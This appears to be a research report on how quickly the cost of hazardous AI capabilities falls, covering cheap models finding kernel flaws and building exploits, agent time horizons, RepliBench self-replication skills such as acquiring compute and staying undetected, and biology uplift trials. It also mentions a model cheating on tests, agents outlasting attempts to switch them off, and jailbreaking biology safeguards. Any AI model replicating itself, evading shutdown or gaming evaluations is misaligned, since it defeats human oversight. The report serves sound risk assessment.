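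Results improved when Semgrep supplied only the relevant function. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 identified part of the FreeBSD flaw's mechanism in all eight runs. Qwen 3.6 Plus, one of the two models classed as open-source, did so in six. Qwen did about as well as Opus 4.6 on the OpenBSD flaw, while the closed model Gemini 3.1 Pro missed it every time.

Semgrep's test is good evidence against the idea that a small model and a simple request could replace Mythos Preview. It is weaker evidence that searching requires an expensive model, because the expensive models in the test, which did not include Mythos Preview, failed too.

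Fort accepted that the original results were an upper limit on what the models would achieve without help, and then built a scanner that searches without that help. The scanner, described in *System Over Model*, has a cheap model summarise each file, look for flaws in it, and review its own findings several times. On the file with the FreeBSD flaw, six models found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and raised a false alarm on the repaired code in one of 18. A report from this scanner therefore raises the odds of a real flaw about 13-fold, compared with 1.5-fold in the simpler test. The two tests used partly different models and few runs, but the improvement is large enough to suggest that the surrounding software matters a lot.

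Some human expertise went into that software. AISLE wrote its prompts after the FreeBSD flaw became public, and they target the common class of programming mistake that the flaw belongs to. The scanner reliably detected only a handful of 15 flaws that AISLE had earlier found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. *System Over Model, Tested*, by clearbluejar, describes an independent run on about 50 files with two open-weight models. That run seemed to miss the FreeBSD flaw altogether, but a second run cast doubt on that conclusion.

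The scan of the full FreeBSD kernel is stronger evidence, because nobody told the model where to look. GPT-5.4 nano, OpenAI's cheapest model at the time, scanned about 35,000 files in ten hours. Hundreds of reports remained after the model reviewed its own findings. AISLE examined the top 30 to 40 with the help of coding assistants and found several real bugs, at least one of which a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed. All the work, including a scan of OpenBSD and the tests on known flaws, cost less than $100 in model fees. FreeBSD later credited AISLE in three security advisories and Anthropic in three from the same release cycle. Because a skilled team did this work, it doesn't show what a cheap model can do for someone without those skills.

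#### From a flaw to a working exploit

None of AISLE's tests required a model to build a working exploit. Fort asked the models how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw and judged several of the answers plausible, but nobody tested them. None of the models came up with the method that Mythos Preview used to get round the main practical obstacle. Fort thinks this creative step may be where the strongest models differ from the others, though tools and repeated attempts would probably narrow the gap.

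Kimi K3's results support that view. It did not take full control of the target on any of ExploitBench's 41 bugs, while the best US models did so on an average of 20. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives overall scores of 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 76.2% for the US models. By contrast, *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026) reports that security researchers already considered the weaker GLM-5.2 equal to Mythos Preview in some bug-finding scenarios.

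GLM-5.3 shows the same gap between finding flaws and exploiting them. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) reports that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known flaws, against 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, which tests exploit building, it scored 54.4%, up from 24% for GLM-5.2 two months earlier. These are Zhipu's own figures.

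Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits on its own. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu and had predicted that this ability would spread. If they are right, the ability took a little over four months to go from Mythos Preview to an open-weight model. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security firm Irregular found the model breaking instructions in some tests, so some of its scores may be too high. AISI has found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so the problem is not specific to open-weight models.

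### The cost of one step and of the whole chain

Much of the dispute came from comparing the cost of one step with the cost of a whole attack. An attacker has to search the code, separate real flaws from false alarms, build an exploit and use it on a target. AISLE showed that the search can be very cheap. If an expert needed an hour to check each of the roughly 35 best reports, at the $120 an hour Ord used for an engineer, the checking would cost about $4,200, over 40 times the model fees. Using a model 13 times cheaper would then cut the combined cost by only about 2%.

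More generally, let s₁, s₂ and so on be each step's share of the total cost, and f₁, f₂ and so on the annual factors by which the steps get cheaper. The annual factor F for the whole chain is given by

1/F = s₁/f₁ + s₂/f₂ + …

For example, suppose that searching makes up 5% of an attack's cost and gets 50x cheaper each year, while everything else gets 3x cheaper. The whole attack then gets about 3.1x cheaper in the first year, and closer to 3x in later years as searching becomes a negligible part of the total. A price series for the search alone would show a 50x drop each year.

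Attackers can use a different model for each step, so they need an expensive one only where cheap ones fail. If no model can do a step, they have to pay a person or give up. The cost of an attack therefore depends most on the hardest step, and tests of cheap models leave out that step most often.

The cost of the chain can also fall suddenly. As Semgrep points out, a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. A model that can build exploits therefore also does much of the checking, so two of the most expensive steps become cheap at once. For this reason, the spread of exploit-building to open-weight models probably matters more than any further fall in the price of scanning.

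Defenders benefit from cheap searches for flaws sooner than attackers do. They need to find, confirm and repair flaws, but Fort notes that they seldom need a full exploit.

### Small models on ordinary hardware

Some harmful uses require far fewer steps. In *Small models, big threats*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Puri (2026) studies fraud, disinformation, voice cloning and faked images, where the AI mostly has to produce a lot of convincing material.

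Puri first measured how quickly models of a given ability shrink, using more than 5,000 open-weight models from a public leaderboard. For each date, Puri took the models that averaged above a chosen score on six general benchmarks and found the size that a quarter of them fell below. With the chosen score set at 35%, that size dropped about tenfold in a year. The highest score on the leaderboard was 52%, so this is a trend among fairly weak models. Puri also acknowledges that developers may have tuned some models to the benchmarks.

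A model a tenth the size costs roughly a tenth as much to run and needs a tenth of the memory, so the result falls within the 5x to 13x range for general prices. Training compute may have fallen by less, because developers often train small models on more data.

Puri then broke past campaigns into pieces of text, images and audio, measured the computing power needed to generate each on an Nvidia V100, an older data-centre chip, and simulated the campaigns many times with varying assumptions. Nearly all the campaigns could run on consumer-grade hardware. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would provide more computing power than the upper estimate for any campaign. Ordinary academic and business workloads needed more computing power than any of the campaigns, so a compute limit low enough to stop the campaigns would also stop much legitimate work. All the models Puri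 considered fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

The simulations measure only how much computing a campaign needs. They assume that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are good enough to carry it out, which Puri says is not fully proven. The assumption is reasonable for persuasive writing, because in a study Puri cites, a model with 7 billion parameters was more persuasive than a human control group. For cyber-offence, it holds at most for some steps. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters found the FreeBSD flaw, but Kimi K3, which is over 90 times larger than that limit, could not take full control of any target on ExploitBench.

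Puri measured the tenfold annual shrinkage in model size on general benchmarks. If the same trend applied to cyber-offence, a model with 30 billion parameters would match Kimi K3's hacking ability in about two years and could run on a good home computer. However, small models may be less reliable on long attacks, which general benchmarks do not test.

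## Tests of autonomous agents

Sustained independent work, such as carrying out a long cyberattack, counts as a hazardous ability in its own right. So do acquiring money or computing power and copying oneself to new machines. An AI system that could do all three might keep running after its developers tried to switch it off. Each ability also has harmless uses, since companies pay for agents that work all day and renting a server is routine. Evaluators have measured sustained work far more often than self-replication, and only sustained work has cost estimates.

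### METR's time horizons

The main measure of sustained work is METR's 50% time horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most of the tasks used to calculate it involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the result. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it successfully. An agent attempts each task six times, within token and time limits, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated to get its score.

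The horizon describes how hard a task is, and agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they can finish. METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task. In a typical long task, later work depends on earlier work, as when each repair to a complex system exposes another fault.

METR (2026) found that the frontier horizon doubled about every 7 months between 2019 and 2025, which is growth of 3.3x a year. Growth has since sped up, and AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data, or 7.2x a year. METR's newest results were published on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that these results put GPT-6 Astra's horizon at tasks that take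 a person about a work week and show the frontier horizon doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or 10x a year.

The horizons of individual models are much less certain than the trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives horizons of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 is 5.3 to 66 hours. Even if the figure for Opus 4.5 were exact, the two models would fit a doubling time of anywhere from three weeks to two and a half years. At that time METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks.

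ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but this wouldn't affect the growth rate if every horizon shifted equally. ErnestScribbler could not test for a bias that grows with task length, which would affect the growth rate. Such a bias is possible because METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short.

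Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks barely get harder as the time a human needs rises from 2 to 30 minutes, but beyond that, difficulty rises almost in proportion to the logarithm of the time. This unevenness matters less for recent models, whose time horizons exceed half an hour, because each further doubling is a roughly equal step in difficulty.

#### Work without a clear right answer

METR's longest-running tests may make agents look better at independent work than they are, because most real work can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two new tests that require judgement. In one, METR asked models to design evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

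*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizon estimates with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam derived the estimates from general benchmark scores rather than METR's measurements, so the ratios are rough. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible for anyone. Even so, such a large gap suggests that agents could do METR's tasks cheaply well before they could cheaply run an operation that depends on banks, hosting companies and suspicious administrators.

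### The price of an hour's work

Ord estimated hourly costs from METR's chart to see whether they rise as horizons grow. If horizons and run costs both triple in a year, the hourly cost stays the same. If run costs grow faster than horizons, agents become less competitive with people even as they take on longer tasks.

Each model's lowest hourly cost ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 to $40 for o3, a hundredfold spread, while the models' horizons differed only about 15-fold. Models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour. Hourly cost also rose steeply within a single model. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour ones. Ord concluded that there was moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially at the frontier, so practical use of agents would fall further and further behind METR's trend.

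METR's published runs suggest much lower costs. At market token prices, GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, whereas Ord's rate implies $240 for a two-hour task. Ord divided the largest budget by the horizon, and also relied on a chart that priced GPT-5 and o3 at o1's higher rates. In the published runs, successes near a frontier model's horizon cost roughly 3% of what a person would, with no upward trend across successive models. That figure is probably somewhat low, because the long tasks a model completes may be those that need little work. Still, the hourly cost at the frontier seems more likely to have stayed flat than to have risen.

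Denain's reply to Ord, published by Epoch AI in February 2026, mainly addressed a related essay in which Ord argued that reinforcement learning helps largely by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, so every use of a better model costs more. Denain agreed that better models cost more at first but doubted that the higher cost would last. Ord's METR comparison includes only models that were at the frontier when they came out, so it leaves out later, cheaper models that can do the same tasks.

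Denain estimated that the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls very roughly 5x to 10x a year. Denain's reasons include distillation, better chips, more concise reasoning, and more efficient software for running models. In Denain's illustration, an AI system first reproduces the web interface of a complex economic model for $50,000. If the cost falls 10x a year, the same job costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

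Ord's frontier costs can rise while Denain's fixed-task costs fall. Suppose the longest task that models can do grows eightfold each year and the hourly cost at the frontier doubles. Once a model has completed a task, the price of that task falls by a factor of seven each year.

| Lowest cost of one task | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-hour task | $50 | $7 | $1 |
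| 40-hour task | no model can do it | $800 | $114 |
| 320-hour task | no model can do it | no model can do it | $12,800 |

Over the two years, a frontier run becomes 256 times more expensive, while the 5-hour task becomes 49 times cheaper. Even if the frontier's hourly cost stayed flat, as METR's runs suggest, a frontier run would become 64 times more expensive because the tasks are longer. An evaluator who recorded only the cost of each year's longest task would wrongly conclude that autonomous work was getting more expensive.

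In this example, every task gets cheaper at the same rate, but long tasks reach any given price much later. The price of the 40-hour task takes about another 2.4 years to fall from $114 to $1.

Denain's range is based on general evidence, and no known price series tracks METR's tasks from when they were first completed. Denain also gives reasons agent work might get cheaper more slowly. Heavily distilled models seem more brittle, and they do disproportionately well on benchmarks. Models may also need to be a certain size to have strong agentic abilities. Once developers reached that minimum size, the price could fall further only through better hardware, more efficient software or shorter reasoning.

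Better software around a model can cut the cost of agent work without a new model. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares an improved agent program with an unoptimised one on a set of cyber tasks. The improved program needed about 13% as many tokens to reach the same 25% success rate, a saving of almost 8x. Denain expects about the same saving from a year of general progress, but developers can't get this much from better software every year.

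### How small errors add up

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that agents often struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step. A few extra mistakes can therefore cancel out the savings from using a cheaper model.

Suppose an expensive model gets each step of a task right 99.5% of the time, and a cheap model that costs a tenth as much per attempt does so 98% of the time. Any mistake makes the attempt fail, and the user pays for each attempt in full until one succeeds.

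| Steps in the task | Success rate, expensive model | Success rate, cheap model | Cost per success, cheap model relative to expensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 98% | 0.10 |
| 50 | 78% | 36% | 0.21 |
| 200 | 37% | 1.8% | 2.1 |

The cheap model makes a single question almost ten times cheaper, but it doesn't lower the cost of the 200-step task, because the expensive model still completes that task for less. To make the task ten times cheaper as well, the cheap model would have to make a quarter as many mistakes. That improvement would raise its score on a benchmark of single questions only from 98% to 99.5%.

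Long tasks can also get cheaper faster than short ones once reliability improves. If the risk of failure is constant throughout a task, as in Ord's half-life model, a model with horizon H completes a task of length L with probability

2^(−L/H),

and needs 2^(L/H) attempts on average. With a horizon of 5 hours, a 40-hour task takes 256 attempts. Doubling the horizon to 10 hours cuts that to 16, and doubling it again cuts it to 4. A one-hour task takes 1.15 attempts at the start and 1.04 at the end, so it gains almost nothing. Compounding errors would therefore keep a long task expensive for longer and then make its price drop abruptly. A rate measured before the drop would be too low, and one measured across it would be too high.

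METR's results show that random errors explain only some of GPT-5's failures. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six attempts on about a third, failed all six on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had an even chance of success, only one task in 32 would have the same result all six times. GPT-5 apparently lacked something it needed for many of the tasks it failed, so paying for more attempts would not have helped.

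Agents can also notice mistakes and repair them. In the 200-step example, if a reliable check every 20 steps let the user repeat only the stretch that went wrong, the cheap model would cost about 14% as much as the expensive one instead of twice as much. Programming offers many such checks because code either runs or fails. An agent trying to stay hidden on someone else's computer would get less feedback, and it could not retry if a mistake led the owner to disconnect it. Concealed operation may therefore get cheaper more slowly than ordinary long programming tasks.

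### Open-weight and small models as agents

METR has measured few open-weight models. Its record includes several from 2025, ending with Kimi K2 Thinking in November, but every model it added between January and May 2026 was closed. A reader's comment on *How far behind are open models?* gives Kimi K2's time horizon as 58 minutes at 50% reliability and 15 minutes at 80%. This matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed model more than eight months older. GPT-5, released three months before Kimi K2 Thinking, had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes.

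An eight-month lag is longer than the three-month lag on Epoch AI's general index at the time. The post compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and finds a similar difference between public and private tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds a test in which models reason about photos of furniture assembly.

| Test | Open-weight lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General index, October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
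| General index, since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Furniture assembly | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
| METR's tasks (Kimi K2) | over 8 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

The lag on METR's tasks is about what one would expect from any private test. Open-weight models also trail by about seven months on furniture assembly, which requires no long chain of actions. So they may lag more on METR's tasks than on the general index mostly because they are tuned to public benchmarks, and they may not be much weaker at autonomous work in particular. AISI provides better evidence that task length matters. It found that GLM-5.2 was further behind on long cyber ranges than on narrow cyber tasks.

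If the frontier horizon doubles every 4.2 months, a model eight months behind has a horizon just over a quarter as long. One measurement from November 2025 can't show whether the lag is growing or shrinking.

There is even less evidence on small models. METR has tested a few, including o4-mini and gpt-oss-120b, but none in the first five months of 2026. Denain's suggestion that strong agents need some minimum size therefore remains untested on the tasks where it matters most.

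### The component skills of self-replication

AISI tests AI models for the skills that self-replication requires. Its RepliBench test has 20 evaluations, and the *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of them. These cover obtaining a model's weights (its parameters), obtaining computing power, copying the model onto a new machine and keeping it running there. RepliBench tests, for example, whether a model can pass the identity checks that financial services require and buy computing power from a cloud provider.

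On AISI's tests of self-replication skills, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two frontier models succeeded more than 60% of the time. On AISI's software tasks that take a person at least an hour, success rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% in mid-2025. The log-odds of success rose by about 1.4 a year on the self-replication tests and 1.6 a year on the software tasks. This similarity is consistent with both depending on general agent ability, but AISI gives only bounds for these success rates, and the two tests may not have matching difficulty scales.

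AISI ran the evaluations in controlled environments, using simplified versions of real-world tasks. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto the new machines and keep access to them. To replicate in the real world, a model would have to complete every stage undetected, so an average across separate skills makes replication look easier than it is. If a model succeeded 90% of the time at each of two early stages and 30% at each of two later ones, its average would be 60%, but it would complete all four only about 7% of the time.

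In 2025 AISI considered models unlikely to replicate themselves under real conditions and had no evidence that any had spontaneously tried to. No RepliBench results from 2026 are known, and the 2025 scores probably understate what current models can do, since the time horizon of frontier models has grown from 2 hours 17 minutes with GPT-5 to about a work week.

No known source gives the cost of the RepliBench tests either. The rise from 5% to 60% shows that models gained skills, but a newer model might have used fewer tokens than its predecessor or a hundred times as many. There is therefore no measure of how much the cost of self-replication has changed, unlike for the cyberattacks whose token use and cost evaluators have recorded.

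Part of the cost of self-replication is a computer large enough to run the copy, and this part can be estimated separately. A copy of Kimi K3, for example, would need data-centre hardware. If capable agents shrank tenfold a year, as Puri found weaker models did, the cost of hosting a copy would fall about as fast. Copying an open-weight model also wouldn't require stealing its weights. Self-replication may therefore become cheap first among open-weight models, even though they trail the frontier.

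## Biology tests of language models and trials with people

A language model can advise on laboratory work but cannot do it. Researchers have therefore given models written tests and run trials with people to measure uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with AI than without it. The test scores suggest that expert-level advice is now very cheap, but the largest trial in a real laboratory suggests that such advice had changed outcomes only a little by mid-2025.

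### The Virology Capabilities Test

The main biology test for language models is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio developed. The version SecureBio used in April 2026 has 322 questions, many with images, about practical problems in virology laboratories. The test leaves out openly hazardous material, so it measures skills that a weapons programme would share with ordinary research.

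Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it selects every true statement and no false one. Scores therefore look low even for people who know the subject. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts averaged 22.2%. With seven statements per question, someone who judged each one correctly 81% of the time, independently of the others, would score about 23%. Raising that accuracy to 91% would roughly halve the errors per statement and more than double the score, to about 52%.

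Cai's *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* reports that GPT-4o, released in May 2024, matched the median expert virologist. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* lists scores of 44% for o3 (April 2025) and 48% for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). In April 2026, SecureBio measured 52.0% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, the highest score it had recorded. GPT-5.5 was the second model, after Gemini 3.1 Pro, to outscore every expert who had taken the test.

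Since o3, the best score has risen by only about 8 points a year, so a two-point difference equals about three months of progress. Two organisations could easily get results that far apart by running the test differently, which makes any lag estimated from these scores rough.

AISI keeps its own biology and chemistry questions private, which makes it harder for developers to tune models to them. AISI gives its figures relative to experts, and the last column of this table shows them converted into approximate scores.

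| AISI's biology tests | Expert score | First model to beat experts | Best model by late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended questions | 38% | early 2024 | about 61% |
| Written troubleshooting | 44% | mid-2024 | about 83% |
| Troubleshooting from images | 42% to 64% | mid-2025 | not given |

Models' chemistry results were catching up with their biology results. Experts scored 48% on the open-ended chemistry questions. AISI also asked models to write complete laboratory protocols. In late 2024, its graders judged some of these feasible for the first time, and AISI confirmed some of the feasible ones in a laboratory.

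Cai, who works on SecureBio's tests, finds that trends in biology are similar to those in other domains. This suggests that frontier models progress at a similar rate across domains, but it does not show whether cheap models improve as quickly.

### The open-weight lag

No known source gives the date when an open-weight model first reached expert level on the VCT. By 2026, several scored far above that level. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the AI company Reflection compared its open-weight model Beam with 12 others on the 107 text-only questions from a newer version of the test. GLM-5.2 scored 56.4%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 52% and Kimi K2.6 50.5%, while experts had scored 21.1%. GLM-5.2's score is not directly comparable with GPT-5.5's 52.0%, because GPT-5.5 answered a different set of questions, including those with images.

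Three related SecureBio tests allow a closer comparison because all their questions are text. SecureBio ran GPT-5.5 on them in April 2026, and Reflection later ran the open-weight models.

| Test | Expert reference | GPT-5.5 | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (routine laboratory knowledge) | 33% | 56.2% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (work with dangerous viruses) | 31% | 64.7% | 61.0% (Beam) |
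| World-Class Biology (rare expert knowledge) | 14% | 53.2% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |

Open-weight models lagged by about three months at most on routine laboratory knowledge, since Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. On the other two tests, no open-weight model that Reflection tested had matched GPT-5.5 by November, about seven months later. The remaining gaps are small, about four questions on human pathogens and five on rare knowledge. Some of the difference may come from the testing, because Reflection used a newer set of pathogen questions and had three open-weight models grade the World-Class Biology answers.

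These results do not show that open-weight models lag further in biology than elsewhere, because they fall on both sides of the general lag of about four to seven months. The lower figure is Epoch AI's. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026) points out that it uses a generous definition of catching up, and gives the gap as 8 index points, which would take almost seven months at the frontier's pace of 14 points a year. No known source gives a lag over the same dates for GPQA Diamond, the general science test.

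Open-weight models may have reached expert level soon after closed models did. All 13 open-weight models scored at least 48.3% on the pathogen test, including gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested without human users, mostly from the first half of 2025, averaged 41.1%. Earlier closed models may have passed the experts' score of 31% long before the open-weight models did, so the lag remains unknown.

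These results can only show a lag. Neither SecureBio nor Reflection published what its tests cost to run, so the results can't show how fast a fixed biology score became cheaper. The costs were probably small, however. Reflection allowed at most 65,536 tokens per answer, which would cost $1.64 even at Opus 4.5's price of $25 per million output tokens.

SecureBio could fill part of this gap if it also recorded the cost of each run. Its public dashboard covers more than three years of models, all scored with the same settings, so adding costs would provide a price series for biology. SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index uses the same method as Epoch AI's general index.

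### Memory, search and images

The table above is consistent with the idea that cheap models have less room for rare facts, since open-weight models had caught up on routine knowledge but not on rare knowledge. Kimi K3, which has over five times as many parameters as Beam, also beat it by about 10 points on both of those tests. Size made no visible difference in virology, where Beam scored slightly higher than Kimi K3 on the text-only VCT and on the pathogen test.

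Reflection gave the models no search tools for these questions. Searching the web could make up for a model's poor memory, but the answers are evidently hard to look up. Novices with ordinary internet access scored 5.1% on the VCT in Zhang and colleagues' trial. The experts averaged 22.2%, with 15 to 30 minutes per question and access to any resource except AI or colleagues. A cheap model might search better than a novice, but no known study compares cheap and expensive models on the VCT with search.

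The lag could be longer than the text results suggest once images are included. In the newer VCT, 172 of the 279 questions require an image, so Reflection's text-only results cover less than 40% of the test. In AISI's tests, frontier models beat experts at troubleshooting from images about a year after they did so from text. Open-weight models may have the same delay.

Data supply could also matter. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, predicts that gaps in biological data will widen the divide between open and proprietary models.

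### Novices working on a computer

Zhang and colleagues, at Scale AI and SecureBio, compared novices who could use AI with novices who had only the internet. Ten people without a science background answered multiple-choice and written questions over two months, alternating between the two conditions. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, mostly did one longer task each, with or without AI. The AI group could use o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and, from about halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

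With AI, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly 3.5-fold. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is the odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), which overstates the change in accuracy.

| Average score | Novices without AI | Novices with AI | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
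| Long virology task, key paper supplied | 58.2% | 53.4% | not given |

AI gave no advantage on the long virology task, where the researchers gave both groups the scientific paper the task was based on. This suggests that AI helped elsewhere mainly by supplying information that novices could not find themselves. However, this is only one task, and a mistake in the instructions and some refusals by the models affected its results.

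Novices did not make full use of the models. On the VCT, o3 alone scored 44%, while novices who could consult it scored 27.7%. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better, so some may have seen a correct answer and chosen a different one.

AISI found an effect of similar size when non-experts wrote plans for laboratory work with viruses. Their odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high with access to a frontier model as with the internet alone (interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI does not give the number of participants or the success rate without AI, so the practical effect is uncertain. If 10% had succeeded without AI, this odds ratio would mean that 34% succeeded with it.

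A small trial with 2026 models gave a much less impressive result. Reflection asked 20 people without science backgrounds to plan how to produce a dangerous virus, giving each person five hours and one AI model. A specialist graded the plans. Nine of the ten people using an early version of Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten using Kimi K3. One Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

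The trial can't establish Reflection's conclusion that neither model offers novices material uplift, because every participant had an AI model and there was no comparison group working without one. Groups of ten are also too small to rule out a fairly high success rate, since two non-zero scores out of ten are consistent with a true rate from about 3% to 56%. Refusals may also have kept some scores down. In a separate test, Beam refused 65% of high-risk biology requests, while most of the other open-weight models refused 36% or fewer.

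The scores are still hard to reconcile with the VCT results. Both models answered about half of the text-only VCT questions correctly, more than twice the experts' score, but 17 of the 20 people using them produced plans that earned no points.

### Novices in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of uplift in physical work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks in an equipped laboratory to work alone on five tasks that stand in for the stages of producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use AI as well.

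The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available during the trial. The companies' extra safety filters were off, so the trial did not measure how much effort it takes to bypass them.

Hong and colleagues had chosen as their main measure whether participants completed the three central tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five people without AI (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, but its 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

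AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier on average. Across all tasks, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

An analysis done after the results were known pooled the tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect is positive. This is consistent with a modest benefit and makes a fivefold one very unlikely, at least for the AI models and users tested.

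The trial was too small to answer its main question because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion.

### Information, skill, materials and time

The price of a model's answers has little effect on the cost of laboratory work. Let m be what someone spends on AI in one attempt, w the cost of everything else, and p the chance that the attempt succeeds. The expected cost of a success is

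(m + w) / p.

Falling model prices reduce only m. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the heaviest AI user used 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks. Even if all were output tokens from Claude Opus 4, at $75 per million, they would have cost $105. The same person could have spent 156 hours in the laboratory. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, that time is worth $3,120, excluding equipment and materials. Making AI 13 times cheaper would lower the combined cost of $3,225 by 3%.

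A better model can also raise p, which matters much more. If AI makes success 1.42 times as likely, the cost of a success falls by about 30%. Across the interval for the 1.42 estimate, the change in cost ranges from a 35% rise to a 62% fall.

However, the saving from a higher p is limited, because a probability cannot exceed one. More than half of the people without AI succeeded at growing cells, so a perfect assistant could make that task only 1.8 times cheaper by preventing failures. For the three central tasks together, the limit is about 15-fold. General benchmark prices fall by nearly that much in a year. Once success was certain, the cost of the physical work could fall further only if people needed less time, equipment or material.

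The trial left out some obstacles. The organisers supplied the laboratory and a stock of materials, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one continuous project. Someone working in secret would have to buy supplies without attracting attention and would have no safety staff. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) lists laboratory access, the user's expertise and the screening of orders among the things AI's contribution depends on.

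Getting a closed model to help with hazardous biology can become more expensive even as tokens get cheaper. AISI tried to break the biological safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes for the first and more than seven hours for the second. At the $120 an hour that Ord used for an engineer, the labor cost rose from $20 to more than $840. Novices might need far longer. AISI also found that basic techniques cheaply remove the trained refusals of open-weight models, so people using those models avoid most of this expense.

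In Zhang and colleagues' trial, 89.6% of participants reported no difficulty getting past such safeguards. However, they were using mid-2025 models to answer test questions, not asking for help with an attack.

Automation could bring down the cost of skill and working time. In May 2026, NTI still saw a significant constraint in the gap between what AI can compute and what it can do in a laboratory. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, laboratories run largely by AI could lower this barrier as they mature. People could then buy skilled work as a service, at a price that might fall much faster than wages, though they would still need materials.

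### Whether the tests overstate the danger or the trials understate it

Written tests may overstate the danger because novices and experts use models differently. Specialists write the test questions in technical language and include the relevant details. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. People in their AI group gradually lost confidence in the models' usefulness. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it.

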